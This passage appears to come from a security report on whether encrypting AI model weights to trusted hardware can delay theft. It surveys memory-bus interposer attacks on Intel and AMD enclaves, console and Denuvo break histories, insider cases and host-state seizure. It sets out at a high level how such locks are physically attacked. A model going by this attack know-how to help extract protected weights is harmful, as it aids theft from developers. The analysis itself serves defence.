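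The costs in the table cover equipment but not salaries, and the poster on TEE.fail does not report how long its six researchers worked. Besides building the interposer, they had to work out how Intel's processors spread data across memory modules and learn to control the protected program closely enough to record the right moment.

The labour probably cost far more than the parts. If six people had worked for a year at $200,000 each, the research would have cost $1.2 million, 1,200 times the price of the equipment. An attacker who used the result to steal eight models would have spent $150,000 on research per model. These figures are assumed, but they show why the $1,000 equipment price is a poor estimate of the first successful attacker's budget.

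The price is more informative about later attackers than about the first ones. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers published all the technical information needed to build their device. Later attackers would therefore be reproducing a known result, which takes much less time than finding it.

The dates on which the attacks became public give a rough idea of how long the chips lasted:

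- AMD launched its Zen 5 server processors in October 2024, and TEE.fail became public a year later.
- Intel launched its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processors, the oldest that TEE.fail affects, in January 2023, two years and nine months before the attack appeared.
- AMD launched EPYC Milan in March 2021. The voltage attack broke its secure processor in the same year, and the software-only attack followed after five years.

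These are the dates on which the attacks became public. Researchers may have started long after a chip went on sale, so the dates don't show how long an attack takes to develop. A state could also have found the same flaw earlier and kept it secret. The dates are therefore a poor basis for assuming, as the worked example does, that a chip will last for 24 months, and two of the processors above were broken within about a year of launch.

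A new chip may also inherit an old weakness. WireTap, which worked on the older DDR4 memory, became public on 30 September 2025, and TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5 on 28 October. The four weeks between the announcements don't show how long the work took, but the same group adapted its method to a new generation of hardware while it was disclosing the first attack.

### Why the vendors will not fix it

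Intel, AMD and NVIDIA responded similarly to these attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM assume an adversary with direct access to the hardware, which its threat model excludes. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls and protections such as Intel's TDX reduce the risk to its accelerators, but TEE.fail broke TDX.

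A threat model is a manufacturer's list of the attacks a product is meant to withstand. Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and fears only hackers, but less so for one who bought the feature to avoid having to trust the data centre. HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin that physical access is "the entire point".

The companies' marketing has added to the confusion. Goodin found that NVIDIA described its TEE as protection against anyone with physical access to the servers, and that Meta and Anthropic made similar claims. Meta said its additional protections would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's TEE.

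Cost is a major reason for the exclusion. Early versions of SGX, which Intel built for personal computers, used a stronger form of encryption that gave a different ciphertext each time it encrypted the same data. Chuang and colleagues report that it could protect 512 megabytes of memory, compared with a terabyte on servers. Extending the stronger encryption to a terabyte would slow servers considerably. Intel told Goodin that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in the cost of ownership.

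Software can imitate the stronger encryption for small amounts of data. The researchers suggest filling half of every 128-bit block with a changing counter so that the ciphertext never repeats. This doubles the memory the data takes up, which would add a terabyte for a terabyte of weights but very little for the few keys that protect them. Developers would have to rewrite the software that handles those keys.

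*SGX.fail* explains that Intel can in principle recover SGX after an attack by updating the processor's internal code and renewing its keys, so that verifiers can reject machines without the update. This does not help against an interposer, because the encryption engine is part of the silicon, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no such update could change it. The owner can remove the flaw only by replacing the processor, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for chips with a better engine.

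Intel's advisory lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail. For a lock that depends on one of these processors, the attack has already been developed, so the Mosca inequality fails for every model whose cover time is longer than the remaining steps take. The remaining delays for a thief come from the list of approved machines and the guards around those machines.

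### The accelerator package

The memory of a data-centre accelerator sits inside the same sealed package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer. To intercept its data, an attacker would have to open the package and reach microscopic connections without destroying the chip. The interposer experiments did not attempt this, so a price of $1,000 or a time of 45 minutes does not indicate how much money or time it would take.

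Probing the H100's control registers tested the accelerator more directly, but the few unexplained values found there do not provide a way to read weights.

The H100 researchers and the Blackwell speed study conflict on whether the accelerator encrypts its memory. If it doesn't, an attacker who reaches the connections inside the package needs no key to read the weights. If it encrypts memory the way server processors do, varied weights would be hard to recover with a dictionary, and the attacker would probably go after the keys instead.

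Even if a thief could read the memory of an opened H100, they would have to open at least 13 of them to steal a one-terabyte model. A thief who operates the chips and decides which one does which part of the work could instead open a single H100 and have it take each place in the group running the model in turn.

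## How long locks on consoles, phones and games have lasted

None of the laboratory attacks reached an accelerator's own memory, so they do not show how long an accelerator can resist attack. Game consoles and phones have a longer record. Their makers sell locked chips to the public, and hackers usually announce when they have broken a lock. A console maker also has to plan for an owner who can work on the machine at home for years, much as a host state could work on the chips in a data centre it controls.

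### From one day to twelve years

In December 2010, the hacking group fail0verflow presented *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), which lists how long devices lasted between launch and first hack. A hack usually meant running Linux or homebrew (hobbyists' own programs) without the maker's approval. The list has usable figures for 11 devices. Apple's iPad lasted one day, the iPhone 11 days and the Apple TV two weeks. Nintendo's Wii lasted one month, Sony's PSP two months, the dbox2 television decoder three months, Microsoft's first Xbox four months and the Nintendo DS six months. The GameCube and the Xbox 360 each lasted a year, and the PlayStation 3 lasted four years.

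The group had extended a slide from 2007, whose author discussed it in the blog post *Playstation 3 Hacking*. He saw a clear link between how good a device's security was and how long hackers needed to break it. The GameCube was an exception. Its security was weak but lasted a year because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. He also pointed out that a hack often opened more than the hackers had wanted. For example, people who broke into the iPhone to run their own programs also defeated the SIM lock, which tied the phone to particular network operators.

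The table sets out five better-documented consoles and Denuvo, a copy-protection program for PC games.

| Product | Launch | First public break | Who did it | Did it work across the design? | Could the maker repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | December 2010 | fail0verflow | Yes | With difficulty, because consoles accept anything signed with the leaked key |
| Xbox One | 2013 | March 2026 | Markus Gaasedelen | On early models only | No |
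| Denuvo | 2014 | 2026, for a general method | A team called DenuvOwO | Yes | The maker is preparing new versions |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | Kate Temkin | Yes, on all consoles then on sale | Not in consoles already sold |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022, in part | Independent modders | On old system software only | Yes, by update |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026, in part | Sammy Hajhamid | Yes, with one particular app | Nintendo withdrew the app from sale |

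### What made the difference

Sony originally let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux. *Playstation 3 Hacking* credits this for the console's long resistance to hacking, since hobbyists had little reason to attack a machine that already ran their software. In September 2009, Sony began selling a slimmer model without the option, and in April 2010 it removed the option from older consoles whose owners installed an update. That August, an Australian company announced a device for running copied games, and in December fail0verflow showed how to defeat the console's security. Days later, as SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported, the hacker George Hotz published the console's root key, which let anyone sign a program so that the console accepted it as Sony's own.

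fail0verflow counted the time taken to hack the PlayStation 3 as 12 months from when Sony closed it to Linux, rather than four years from launch, on the theory that the closure motivated the hackers. Readers of the blog disputed this. One argued that a commercial device takes longer to develop than the four months between the April update and the device's appearance in August, so its developers had probably started before the update. The dates fit the theory but can't prove it.

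The lock on the Nintendo Switch lasted 13 months. Temkin, a member of the hacking collective ReSwitched, found a flaw in the start-up code of the console's NVIDIA Tegra X1 chip. Her *Vulnerability Disclosure* reported that the flaw compromised the chip's whole root of trust, on which every later security check depends, and exposed secrets burned into the silicon. The attacker needed physical access to the console. According to Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018), the flaw affected every Switch then available.

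Nintendo did not design that chip, and other companies were already using it. SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) lists Google's Pixel C tablet and NVIDIA's Shield media player. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the affected processors as released before 2016. The flaw could therefore have been discovered more than a year before Nintendo sold its first Switch, and anyone who had found it in a Shield in 2016 could have broken the Switch's lock on launch day. The later models in the worked example had the same problem.

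The Xbox One's lock lasted about 12 years, far longer than the others. Gaasedelen presented his attack at the RE//verse security conference in 2026. He disturbed the power supply of the security processor, the small chip that checks all other software as the console starts. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, quotes an account that the attack also lets people decrypt games and firmware. Microsoft can't repair the flaw because it is in the silicon.

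This attack took much longer to develop than it takes to repeat. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, finding reliable settings took millions of trial runs, after which about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded. If each attempt took two seconds, a million trial runs would take 23 days on one console, while a successful attack with known settings would take less than six hours on average. Most of the 12 years passed before anyone had built instruments to follow what the chip was doing and found a place to attack.

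TechSpot notes that newer consoles had largely replaced the Xbox One by then, so the practical threat to Microsoft may be limited. The time to break was therefore longer than the cover time, at least for the sale of new games.

Sony has repaired some of the flaws in the PlayStation 5. Di Benedetto (2022), in *Modders have jailbroken the PlayStation 5 on year-old firmware*, reported that the first break let people install copies of games but not play them. A more recent project uses a flaw in the console's hypervisor to run Linux, but it works only on older system software because Sony's 2022 updates closed the flaw at least in part, according to Hackaday's *Running Linux On The PS5 With A Hypervisor Exploit* (2026). Keys are harder to replace. At the end of 2025, someone published what they claimed were the keys burned into the console's processor. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys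 leaked* explains that Sony could change them only in chips it had not yet made. The leak doesn't unlock a console by itself, but it makes searching for further flaws easier.

### How the choice of cases changes the median

For the 11 devices on the 2010 list, the median time to the first public break is three months. Adding the four later consoles raises the median to six months. Other selections from the same 15 devices give very different results.

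| Devices counted | Number | Median time to first public break |
|---|---|---|
| The 2010 list | 11 | 3 months |
| The 2010 list and the four later consoles | 15 | 6 months |
| Games consoles only | 11 | 12 months |
| Consoles launched since 2013 | 4 | About 20 months |
| PlayStation 3, Switch and Xbox One | 3 | 4 years |

One device can change the median of a small group a lot. Counting the PlayStation 3's time from the end of Linux support, as fail0verflow suggests, would lower the median of the last group from four years to 13 months. The median of all 15 devices would remain six months.

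These selections also mix different kinds of break. Hacking the iPad meant running unapproved programs, which does not require the chip's secrets. Someone stealing encrypted weights needs a key or the readable contents of protected memory. The closest matches among the 15 devices are the PlayStation 3, the Switch and the Xbox One, whose breaks exposed keys, fused secrets or encrypted software. These three cases range from 13 months to 12 years, so they are too few and too spread out for a useful average.

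The list of times to first break also leaves out devices that nobody had opened, such as the PlayStation 3, which was listed as "not yet" on the 2007 slide. Including such devices would raise the median.

The worked example earlier assumed a chip resists for 24 months. Only the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One lasted that long, although the PlayStation 5 came within a month of it. Suppose an accelerator lasts as long as the Switch, models need six months of protection, and the remaining steps take no time. A model must then be released by month 7 to get its full six months. If the accelerator lasts only six months, the median, only a model released on the chip's launch day gets the full six months.

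### A lock whose only purpose is delay

Game publishers use Denuvo software to delay illegal copying. Most of a game's sales come soon after release, so a few weeks of protection can pay for the software even if hackers later remove it.

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated the value of that delay in the journal *Entertainment Computing*. He studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the online game shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Some were cracked within days, while others stayed protected for months. Because publishers could not control when a crack would appear, he treated the timing as close to random. He compared the sales of cracked games with those of similar games that were still protected.

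According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week cost a publisher 20 per cent of revenue, while one that appeared after six weeks cost 5 per cent. Over the first 12 weeks, the average loss was 15 per cent and the median 20, according to Heise's *Games* and HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money*, which quotes Volckmann's paper. Slashdot gives the average as 19 per cent. After 12 weeks, the games earned so little that a crack made practically no difference, and Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove the protection at little cost.

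Volckmann's revenue figures are estimates based on user reviews and player numbers, because he did not have sales records. The timing of cracks may also be less random than he assumed. If hackers worked first on the games that were selling best, comparing those games with weaker sellers would make the loss from a crack look smaller than it was.

The formula for decaying value fits his results fairly well. The loss from a crack falls from 20 per cent of revenue in week 1 to 5 per cent in week 6, which is two halvings in five weeks, or a half-life of two and a half weeks. At that rate, a crack in week 12 would cost about 1 per cent of revenue, close to the negligible loss that he found. Games need only a short cover time because their sales fall so fast. A model whose value halves every four months would take about 18 months to lose the same proportion of its value.

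The size of the revenue loss from cracked games does not carry over to AI models. A publisher whose game was cracked in the first week still kept about 80 per cent of its revenue, because most customers went on paying, but one stolen copy of a model's weights can give a rival laboratory or a foreign state everything it wanted. The useful part of this research for AI models is its method, which compares products that lost their protection at different ages.

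### How Denuvo lost its delay

For about a decade, hackers had to take Denuvo apart separately for each game. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* describes this as laborious work that could take months. In 2026, pirates began using a general method that leaves the game mostly unchanged and gives false information to Denuvo's checks. They released *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its launch and *Crimson Desert* on its first day.

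This was a class break, so each further game took little extra work. Maruccia, in *Denuvo may have reached the end*, reported that pirates could crack or bypass every known PC game with Denuvo, except possibly some virtual-reality titles. This included older games whose protection had lasted a long time.

Denuvo typically protected a game for weeks or months, while the technology as a whole lasted about 12 years before a class break. An owner who looked only at individual games would have seen a lock that reliably delayed pirates, with little warning that the delay was about to shrink to hours.

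According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, players who use the bypass must switch off almost all of Windows' low-level security and trust a program written by pirates. That may deter some players, but someone stealing a valuable model could set aside a machine for the purpose.

Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, says it is working on new versions for the affected games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported a lawsuit in September against a hacker known as Voices38, who removes the protection itself. A lawsuit may discourage other hobbyists, but it would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

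### What carries over to accelerators

The people who opened these devices had little money. A reader of *Playstation 3 Hacking* estimated that the hacker who attacked the original Xbox had spent less than $200 on equipment and destroyed one console, though the attack did not require destroying it. He added that few people would invest in an attack without knowing whether it would work. States can accept that risk and pay several teams to try different methods at once, so they should need less time than hobbyists did to break the same chip.

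Hobbyists also had plenty of chips to practise on. According to the conference programme for the talk by bushing and colleagues, more than 145 million Wiis, Xbox 360s and PlayStation 3s were in circulation. Accelerators cost far more and sit in guarded buildings, so fewer people can experiment on them. Experiments may also take longer. If restarting an accelerator took one minute instead of two seconds, a million trial runs would take almost two years on one chip, or about ten weeks on ten. This would delay an amateur with one accelerator, but not a host state with thousands.

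The effort attackers put into breaking a lock also depends on the reward. Hobbyists wanted to run their own software, and they largely left the GameCube alone while something more interesting was available. The weights of a frontier model are worth far more to a thief than a console that runs Linux, and the people who would want them are less likely to switch to an easier target for fun.

The Switch also shows that an attack can exist for months before it is published. When Temkin published the Switch flaw, fail0verflow already had an attack called ShofEL2. Softpedia, in *An unpatchable flaw was found in Nvidia Tegra X1 chip*, believed it used the same flaw. The group had set a 90-day waiting period before publication, due to end on 25 April 2018, so it must have had the attack by late January, three months before the public date and ten months after launch. Both teams meant to publish, but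 a thief would not, so an owner who waits for a public break before changing chips may be years late.

Some differences from consoles favour the owner of an accelerator. A console has to run games without an internet connection, so it must already contain most of what it needs to decrypt them. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) noted that Nintendo could still try to detect hacked Switches and exclude them from online play. But their owners could go on using them offline. For an accelerator, a key server can withhold the weight key from a chip that is no longer trusted, if the owner knows about the flaw and the attacker cannot forge an approved chip's report.

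Other differences favour the attacker. Microsoft designed the Xbox One to resist attacks by its owner, and the console's security processor varied the timing of its operations to make physical attacks harder. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so the 12 years the Xbox One's protection lasted are weak evidence of how long the protection on NVIDIA's accelerators would last.

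The Switch 2 hack suggests that attack development may be getting faster. Until recently, experts had expected the console to hold for many more years, according to Kainz's *Hacker haben die Switch 2 geknackt*. Hajhamid used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to search for a flaw, which took about two weeks according to the-geek.ru's *SmileBasic 4 помогла частично взломать Nintendo Switch 2 без модчипа*. He automated the testing with two consoles and a mechanical switch that restarted them, according to mobiFlip's *Nintendo Switch 2*. His attack does not control the core of the operating system, and users have to repeat it after every restart. It also relies on a software flaw in an app, which is a much easier target than the silicon of a security processor. Still, a machine can also do the repetitive trial runs that made the Xbox One attack so laborious.

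## Attackers with physical access: insiders and host states

Console hackers own the machine they attack and can work on it for years. In a data centre, an attacker's time with an accelerator depends on their position. A visitor may get a few minutes beside a rack, while a technician comes back every shift. A state that controls the building can keep whole racks for as long as it likes, and its staff need not fear arrest.

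### How access changes the timing

A visitor might have enough time for the published attacks on Intel's processors, which took between three and 45 minutes per machine. But the attacker also has to fit a circuit board beneath a memory module, which normally means switching the server off, and TEE.fail also required control of the operating system. When the server restarts, it has to request its weight key again, and the owner can see that the request was unscheduled. After a technician's visit, the same request looks routine because technicians switch servers off and replace memory as part of their job.

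Large cloud companies make unauthorised physical access difficult. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google protects its data centres with armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. It argues that an interposer attack there would be conspicuous, because several people would have to bring in the equipment, install it and retrieve the data, and any of them might talk. A single employee with privileged access to the cloud company's firmware could do similar damage without going near a server.

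The table shows how long three attackers would need for extractions of different lengths, assuming the visitor gets 15 minutes once, the technician has one undisturbed hour in each of 200 shifts a year, and the state works round the clock on 100 chips.

| Attacker | Extraction that takes 1 hour | Extraction that takes 40 hours | A million trial runs of one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |
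| Technician | One shift | About ten weeks | 83 years |
| Host state | One hour | Under two days | One week |

If the model's value halves every four months, the technician still gets about two-thirds of it after ten weeks of work. The owner can make this harder by restarting every server once a week, which replaces the session keys and forces a thief working on the old ones to begin again. Restarting does not help against an attack on secrets burned into the chip, because those stay the same.

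A technician can also do the trial runs at home on a purchased chip and do only the extraction at work. An attack that destroys the chip is riskier for a technician, because someone will notice that an accelerator is missing, but a host state can accept losing hundreds of them.

### Insider cases at Google and OpenAI

Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the systems behind its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that, according to prosecutors, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left. CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms* reported that Google discovered the uploads after learning that he had presented himself as a company's chief executive at an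 investor conference in Beijing. He gave notice at around the same time, so the theft went undetected for about 19 months after the first upload.

Ding's public appearance in Beijing gave him away, rather than anything on Google's network. Office records did not reveal his absence either. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's identity card to make it look as though he was at work while he was in China promoting his company. A data centre that records badges rather than people could likewise miss a stranger using someone else's badge.

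Ding took documents rather than model weights. They described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Encrypting weights to specific chips would not have stopped him, because his job gave him readable copies of the documents. Such documents could help someone break that encryption, since an attacker who knows how a chip works needs less time to develop an attack on it.

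The 19 months of undetected access matter more than the files. In the worked example, the owner releases a model every three months, so an insider with a finished attack could take seven models in turn over that period. Until the access was detected, the owner would have no reason to change a key or replace a chip.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. In October, more than four years after the first upload, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over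 trade secret theft*).

The other case came to light much faster. US prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder by plugging it into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI's staff found it on about 30 September 2026, two days after it was installed, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Cameras had filmed him near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Agents arrested him on 9 October.

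OpenAI says the charged engineer took no weights, source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government directed him. No plea has been reported, and he is presumed innocent. Encrypting the weights would have made no difference here either, because the recorder was meant to capture conversation.

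Two cases are too few for an average, and any such list omits undiscovered thefts. A plausible reason for the gap between two days and 19 months is that staff can find a physical recorder, while copying a file leaves the original in place. An interposer is also a physical object, so regular server inspections could expose one if they happen while it is installed.

Neither of these men attacked a weight file. Whether the lock would stop an insider who did depends on that person's job.

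| Insider | Does accelerator-bound encryption stop the theft? |
|---|---|
| Researcher who works with readable weights during training | No |
| Cloud administrator who copies the stored file | Yes, unless the same person can change access to the key |
| Technician who removes disks | Yes |
| Technician who attacks a running server | Only for as long as the chips resist |
| Administrator of the key server | No |
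| Engineer who approves the code that runs inside the TEE | No, unless a colleague checks the code |

### Seizure of the site

A state that sends soldiers into a data centre will find encrypted files on the disks. If the owner releases keys from an outside server, only the running machines hold anything the state can use.

The state therefore has to keep those machines supplied with power and cooling, and cut the network before the owner can send a command to stop. It cannot restart the machines afterwards. An interposer is little use on them, since installing one means removing a memory module, which would crash the server. The state could attack other machines in the building and forge their attestation reports, but an owner who knows about the seizure will refuse to send those machines a key.

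A state that has a working attack before it seizes the chips gets nearly the full value of the model. If it starts its research only on the day of the seizure and needs 24 months, a model that loses half its value every four months will be worth 1/64 of its original value by the time the attack works.

The owner can reduce the danger by making the key temporary. Software in the TEE could erase the weights unless the key server renewed its permission every hour. The TEE would need a clock that the host cannot stop, and a long network failure would interrupt the service. Temporary keys do not protect weights that the state can extract within the hour.

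War can put a site beyond the owner's reach without any formal seizure. Two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were hit in March 2026. In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to data stored only in one of its zones there, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). The owner of such a site may be unable to check who has removed equipment from the building. That matters most when the key is bound to a chip, because someone could take the disks and the matching accelerator together.

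A host state that has finished developing its attack has little reason to send soldiers, because it gains more by leaving the data centre open and its customers unsuspecting. In the worked example, the state can take each of the last eight models soon after release. Seizing the building in month 24 would get it only the first of these and end the supply.

### Legal compulsion

A state can also order a company to help. The US government, for example, can send a national security letter, which demands records and forbids the recipient to tell the customer. It issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The essay's author, who works for Ritual, a company that depends on TEEs, expects that someone with such a letter could get most of what they wanted through the cloud company's lawyers.

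The author argues that a government could defeat a TEE's protection of data with help from both the cloud company and the chip maker, but not from either alone. The cloud company controls the firmware, the network and the other channels around the TEE, so it could copy what passes through them. The chip maker could supply the keys that identify individual processors. The author calls the chip maker's role speculative, because it assumes that Intel and AMD keep copies of the root keys they put into their chips.

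The argument does not need that assumption for NVIDIA accelerators. A verifier accepts an accelerator if its certificates lead back to NVIDIA's root certificate. Anyone who could make NVIDIA sign a false certificate could therefore pass off their own machine as a genuine accelerator and ask the key server for the weights. The verifier would have no technical means of detecting this.

A national security letter looks like a weak tool for this because it demands records, which is far less than ordering a company to sign false certificates or change firmware. The figure of 11,000 shows that secret demands are routine, but not that governments use them to break TEEs.

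Governments also differ in which companies they can compel. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, as are the largest cloud companies, so the US government could in principle approach both the chip makers and the operators. A Gulf state that hosts an American developer's site can give orders to the operator but not to NVIDIA's signing department. A European developer that rents American servers in the United States is exposed to one government that could approach both the operator and the chip maker.

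Some defences rely on the operator's concern for its reputation. Attestation certifies what code is running but not where, so *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links the TEE's report to evidence from a second security chip that the cloud company has certified. A customer can then tell that a machine is in that company's data centre, which stops a thief from passing off a server at home as one in the cloud. The scheme assumes that a cloud company would lose more through damage to its reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines.

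That assumption is reasonable for a company acting freely, but a state order takes the decision away from it, and secrecy prevents most of the damage to its reputation. The assumption is weaker still where the state and the operator are close. The UAE's national-security adviser controls G42, the country's main AI company, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

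Hosting a model in several countries makes it harder to keep secret, because each operator that holds the whole model gives one more government the chance to obtain it. This arrangement does make tampering easier to detect, since one honest operator running the same program is enough to reveal that another has altered the results.

### The host's own chip laboratories

Once a state has the machines and no reason to hurry, how quickly it can extract the keys depends on its laboratories. Semiconductor companies routinely open faulty chips and examine them with ion beams and electron microscopes, and the same skills apply to reading secrets from a working chip.

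A host with a leading chip industry already has the instruments and people needed to attack a chip. For example, TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's accelerators, is based in Taiwan. A chip's manufacturer has its physical layout, but that does not give it the designer's keys for signing firmware. The host still has to find a weakness, but it can start at once with several teams.

A host state without this industry must recruit engineers and equip a laboratory, pay a foreign laboratory, or buy a finished attack from another state. Recruitment takes time and can alert the owner, since specialists in this field know one another and some will decline. An engineer with the right knowledge may also approach the state. Late in 2023, Ding applied to a Chinese government programme that funds technology specialists to work in China. Buying a finished attack is the fastest route because the host doesn't have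 to develop one.

A host state is in the strongest position when its own firms designed the accelerators. The designer has the plans, test functions and signing keys, and could build a weakness into the chips. The lock then protects the weights only if the company refuses to help its own government. This would be the case for an American model at a Chinese site with Huawei accelerators, or a Chinese model at an American site with NVIDIA accelerators.

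The next table puts assumed development times into the worked example, in which an owner releases 16 models over four years and each needs six months of protection.

| Host | Assumed development time | Last model with full protection | Models with full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own firms designed the accelerators | None | None | 0 of 16 |
| It has a leading chip industry | 12 months | Month 6 | 3 of 16 |
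| It has to hire or buy the skill | 24 months | Month 18 | 7 of 16 |

Nobody has published measured times for these hosts, and the 12 and 24 months are placeholders. With those values, choosing a country where recruitment would add a year to the time the host needs to break the lock would fully protect four more models.

The host needs accelerators to practise on, but it doesn't have to get them from a customer. Since July 2026, UAE government agencies have been able to buy advanced American AI chips without an export licence. End-use rules still apply, but a laboratory could study a few chips out of thousands without anyone outside noticing.

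In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked AI security tasks by importance. They put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells AI security services and could profit from the recommendations. Still, the first choice fits the problem, because deterrence is one of the few defences that do not depend on how well a state's laboratories understand the chip.

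### Locked weights under a treaty

Two rival states might agree that each may keep a locked copy of a powerful model in its own data centre, while the other state or a joint body holds the keys. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider related agreements in which AI chips help to enforce the rules. The chips could either let the parties check that everyone complies, or enforce international rules automatically and receive changes as cryptographically signed updates. Aarne and Petrie conclude that comprehensive agreements could remain stable under reasonable assumptions about what states want.

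A treaty can protect the weights much better if the host state only stores a reserve copy than if it also runs the model. If the state stores the encrypted file and the key never enters the country, its laboratories can attack only the cipher. If the state may also run the model, the key or the readable weights have to be inside chips on its territory, where its engineers can spend years trying to extract them.

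Splitting the key among several parties stops any one of them from unlocking the model alone, but it gives no protection once they have released their shares, because the complete key is then in the chip.

The treaty may also need a longer cover time than a company does. A company no longer needs the lock once a competitor overtakes its model. But if the parties locked the model because it can help someone build a weapon, they may want the lock to last as long as the agreement. A chip that resists attack for two years cannot protect a model in use under a ten-year treaty unless the parties keep replacing the hardware before each design fails.

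Inspections help by making theft risky. But if extraction takes a week and inspectors come once a month, they may find a broken seal weeks after the weights were stolen. The inspectors can prove a violation, and the other party can leave the treaty, but neither can retrieve the copy. Inspections therefore deter a host state only if it values the agreement more than the model.

The parties also have to agree on whose chips to use. A state that supplies its own accelerators knows their weaknesses, while a state that accepts its rival's has to worry about hidden controls. Aarne and Petrie propose a shared standard design, which both sides can examine. This also gives both sides' laboratories a detailed description of what they would have to break. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, but physical defences have a worse record in this respect.

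The signed updates create a similar conflict. Whoever can change the rules on another country's chips can also switch off that country's access, and Aarne and Petrie list safeguards against this abuse among the problems to solve. A state that fears losing the model in a crisis has a reason to prepare an attack even if it intends to keep the treaty.

### What hosting agreements require

The UAE is the clearest current example of a host that wants foreign AI data centres and lacks its own accelerator industry. The US government could have made weight security a condition of access to chips. The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in its last weeks, would have controlled exports of model weights as well as chips. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before the compliance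 deadline, that it would withdraw the rule, and then made large chip deals in the Gulf without disclosing important terms.

In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, relaxed the rules for the UAE further. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives licence-free access to advanced AI chips to three groups:

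- UAE government agencies.
- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Listed American AI companies and their subsidiaries. There are eight of these companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM.

BIS still requires licences for other recipients in the country. Companies must apply to join the list, and BIS will consider national security and their record of compliance. Each approved company has a separate entry specifying what it may receive. BIS's explanation of the rule sets no condition on where developers may keep model weights, how they must encrypt them or who may hold the keys.

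Critics see this as a loss of leverage. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, an opinion article, argues that Emirati companies can now host leading models without the security restrictions the administration once promised, which will make it much harder to prevent theft of the weights. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States received in return. The administration bases its case on the UAE's support in the war against Iran, investments in the United States and export controls. BIS also keeps an officer in the country to monitor trade in sensitive goods, but that officer's work concerns chip diversion, and a state can steal weights without moving any chips.

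The only condition with a date requires G42 and Core42 to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to BIS to keep their status. Export-control specialists said in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how the companies could satisfy it. Incorporation in an American state might be enough, or the companies might have to sell a majority stake.

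American ownership would give US courts and agencies more power over the operator, but the UAE could still send police or engineers into a data centre on its territory. For the owner of the weights, the location of the data centre and the key server matters more than the operator's nationality.

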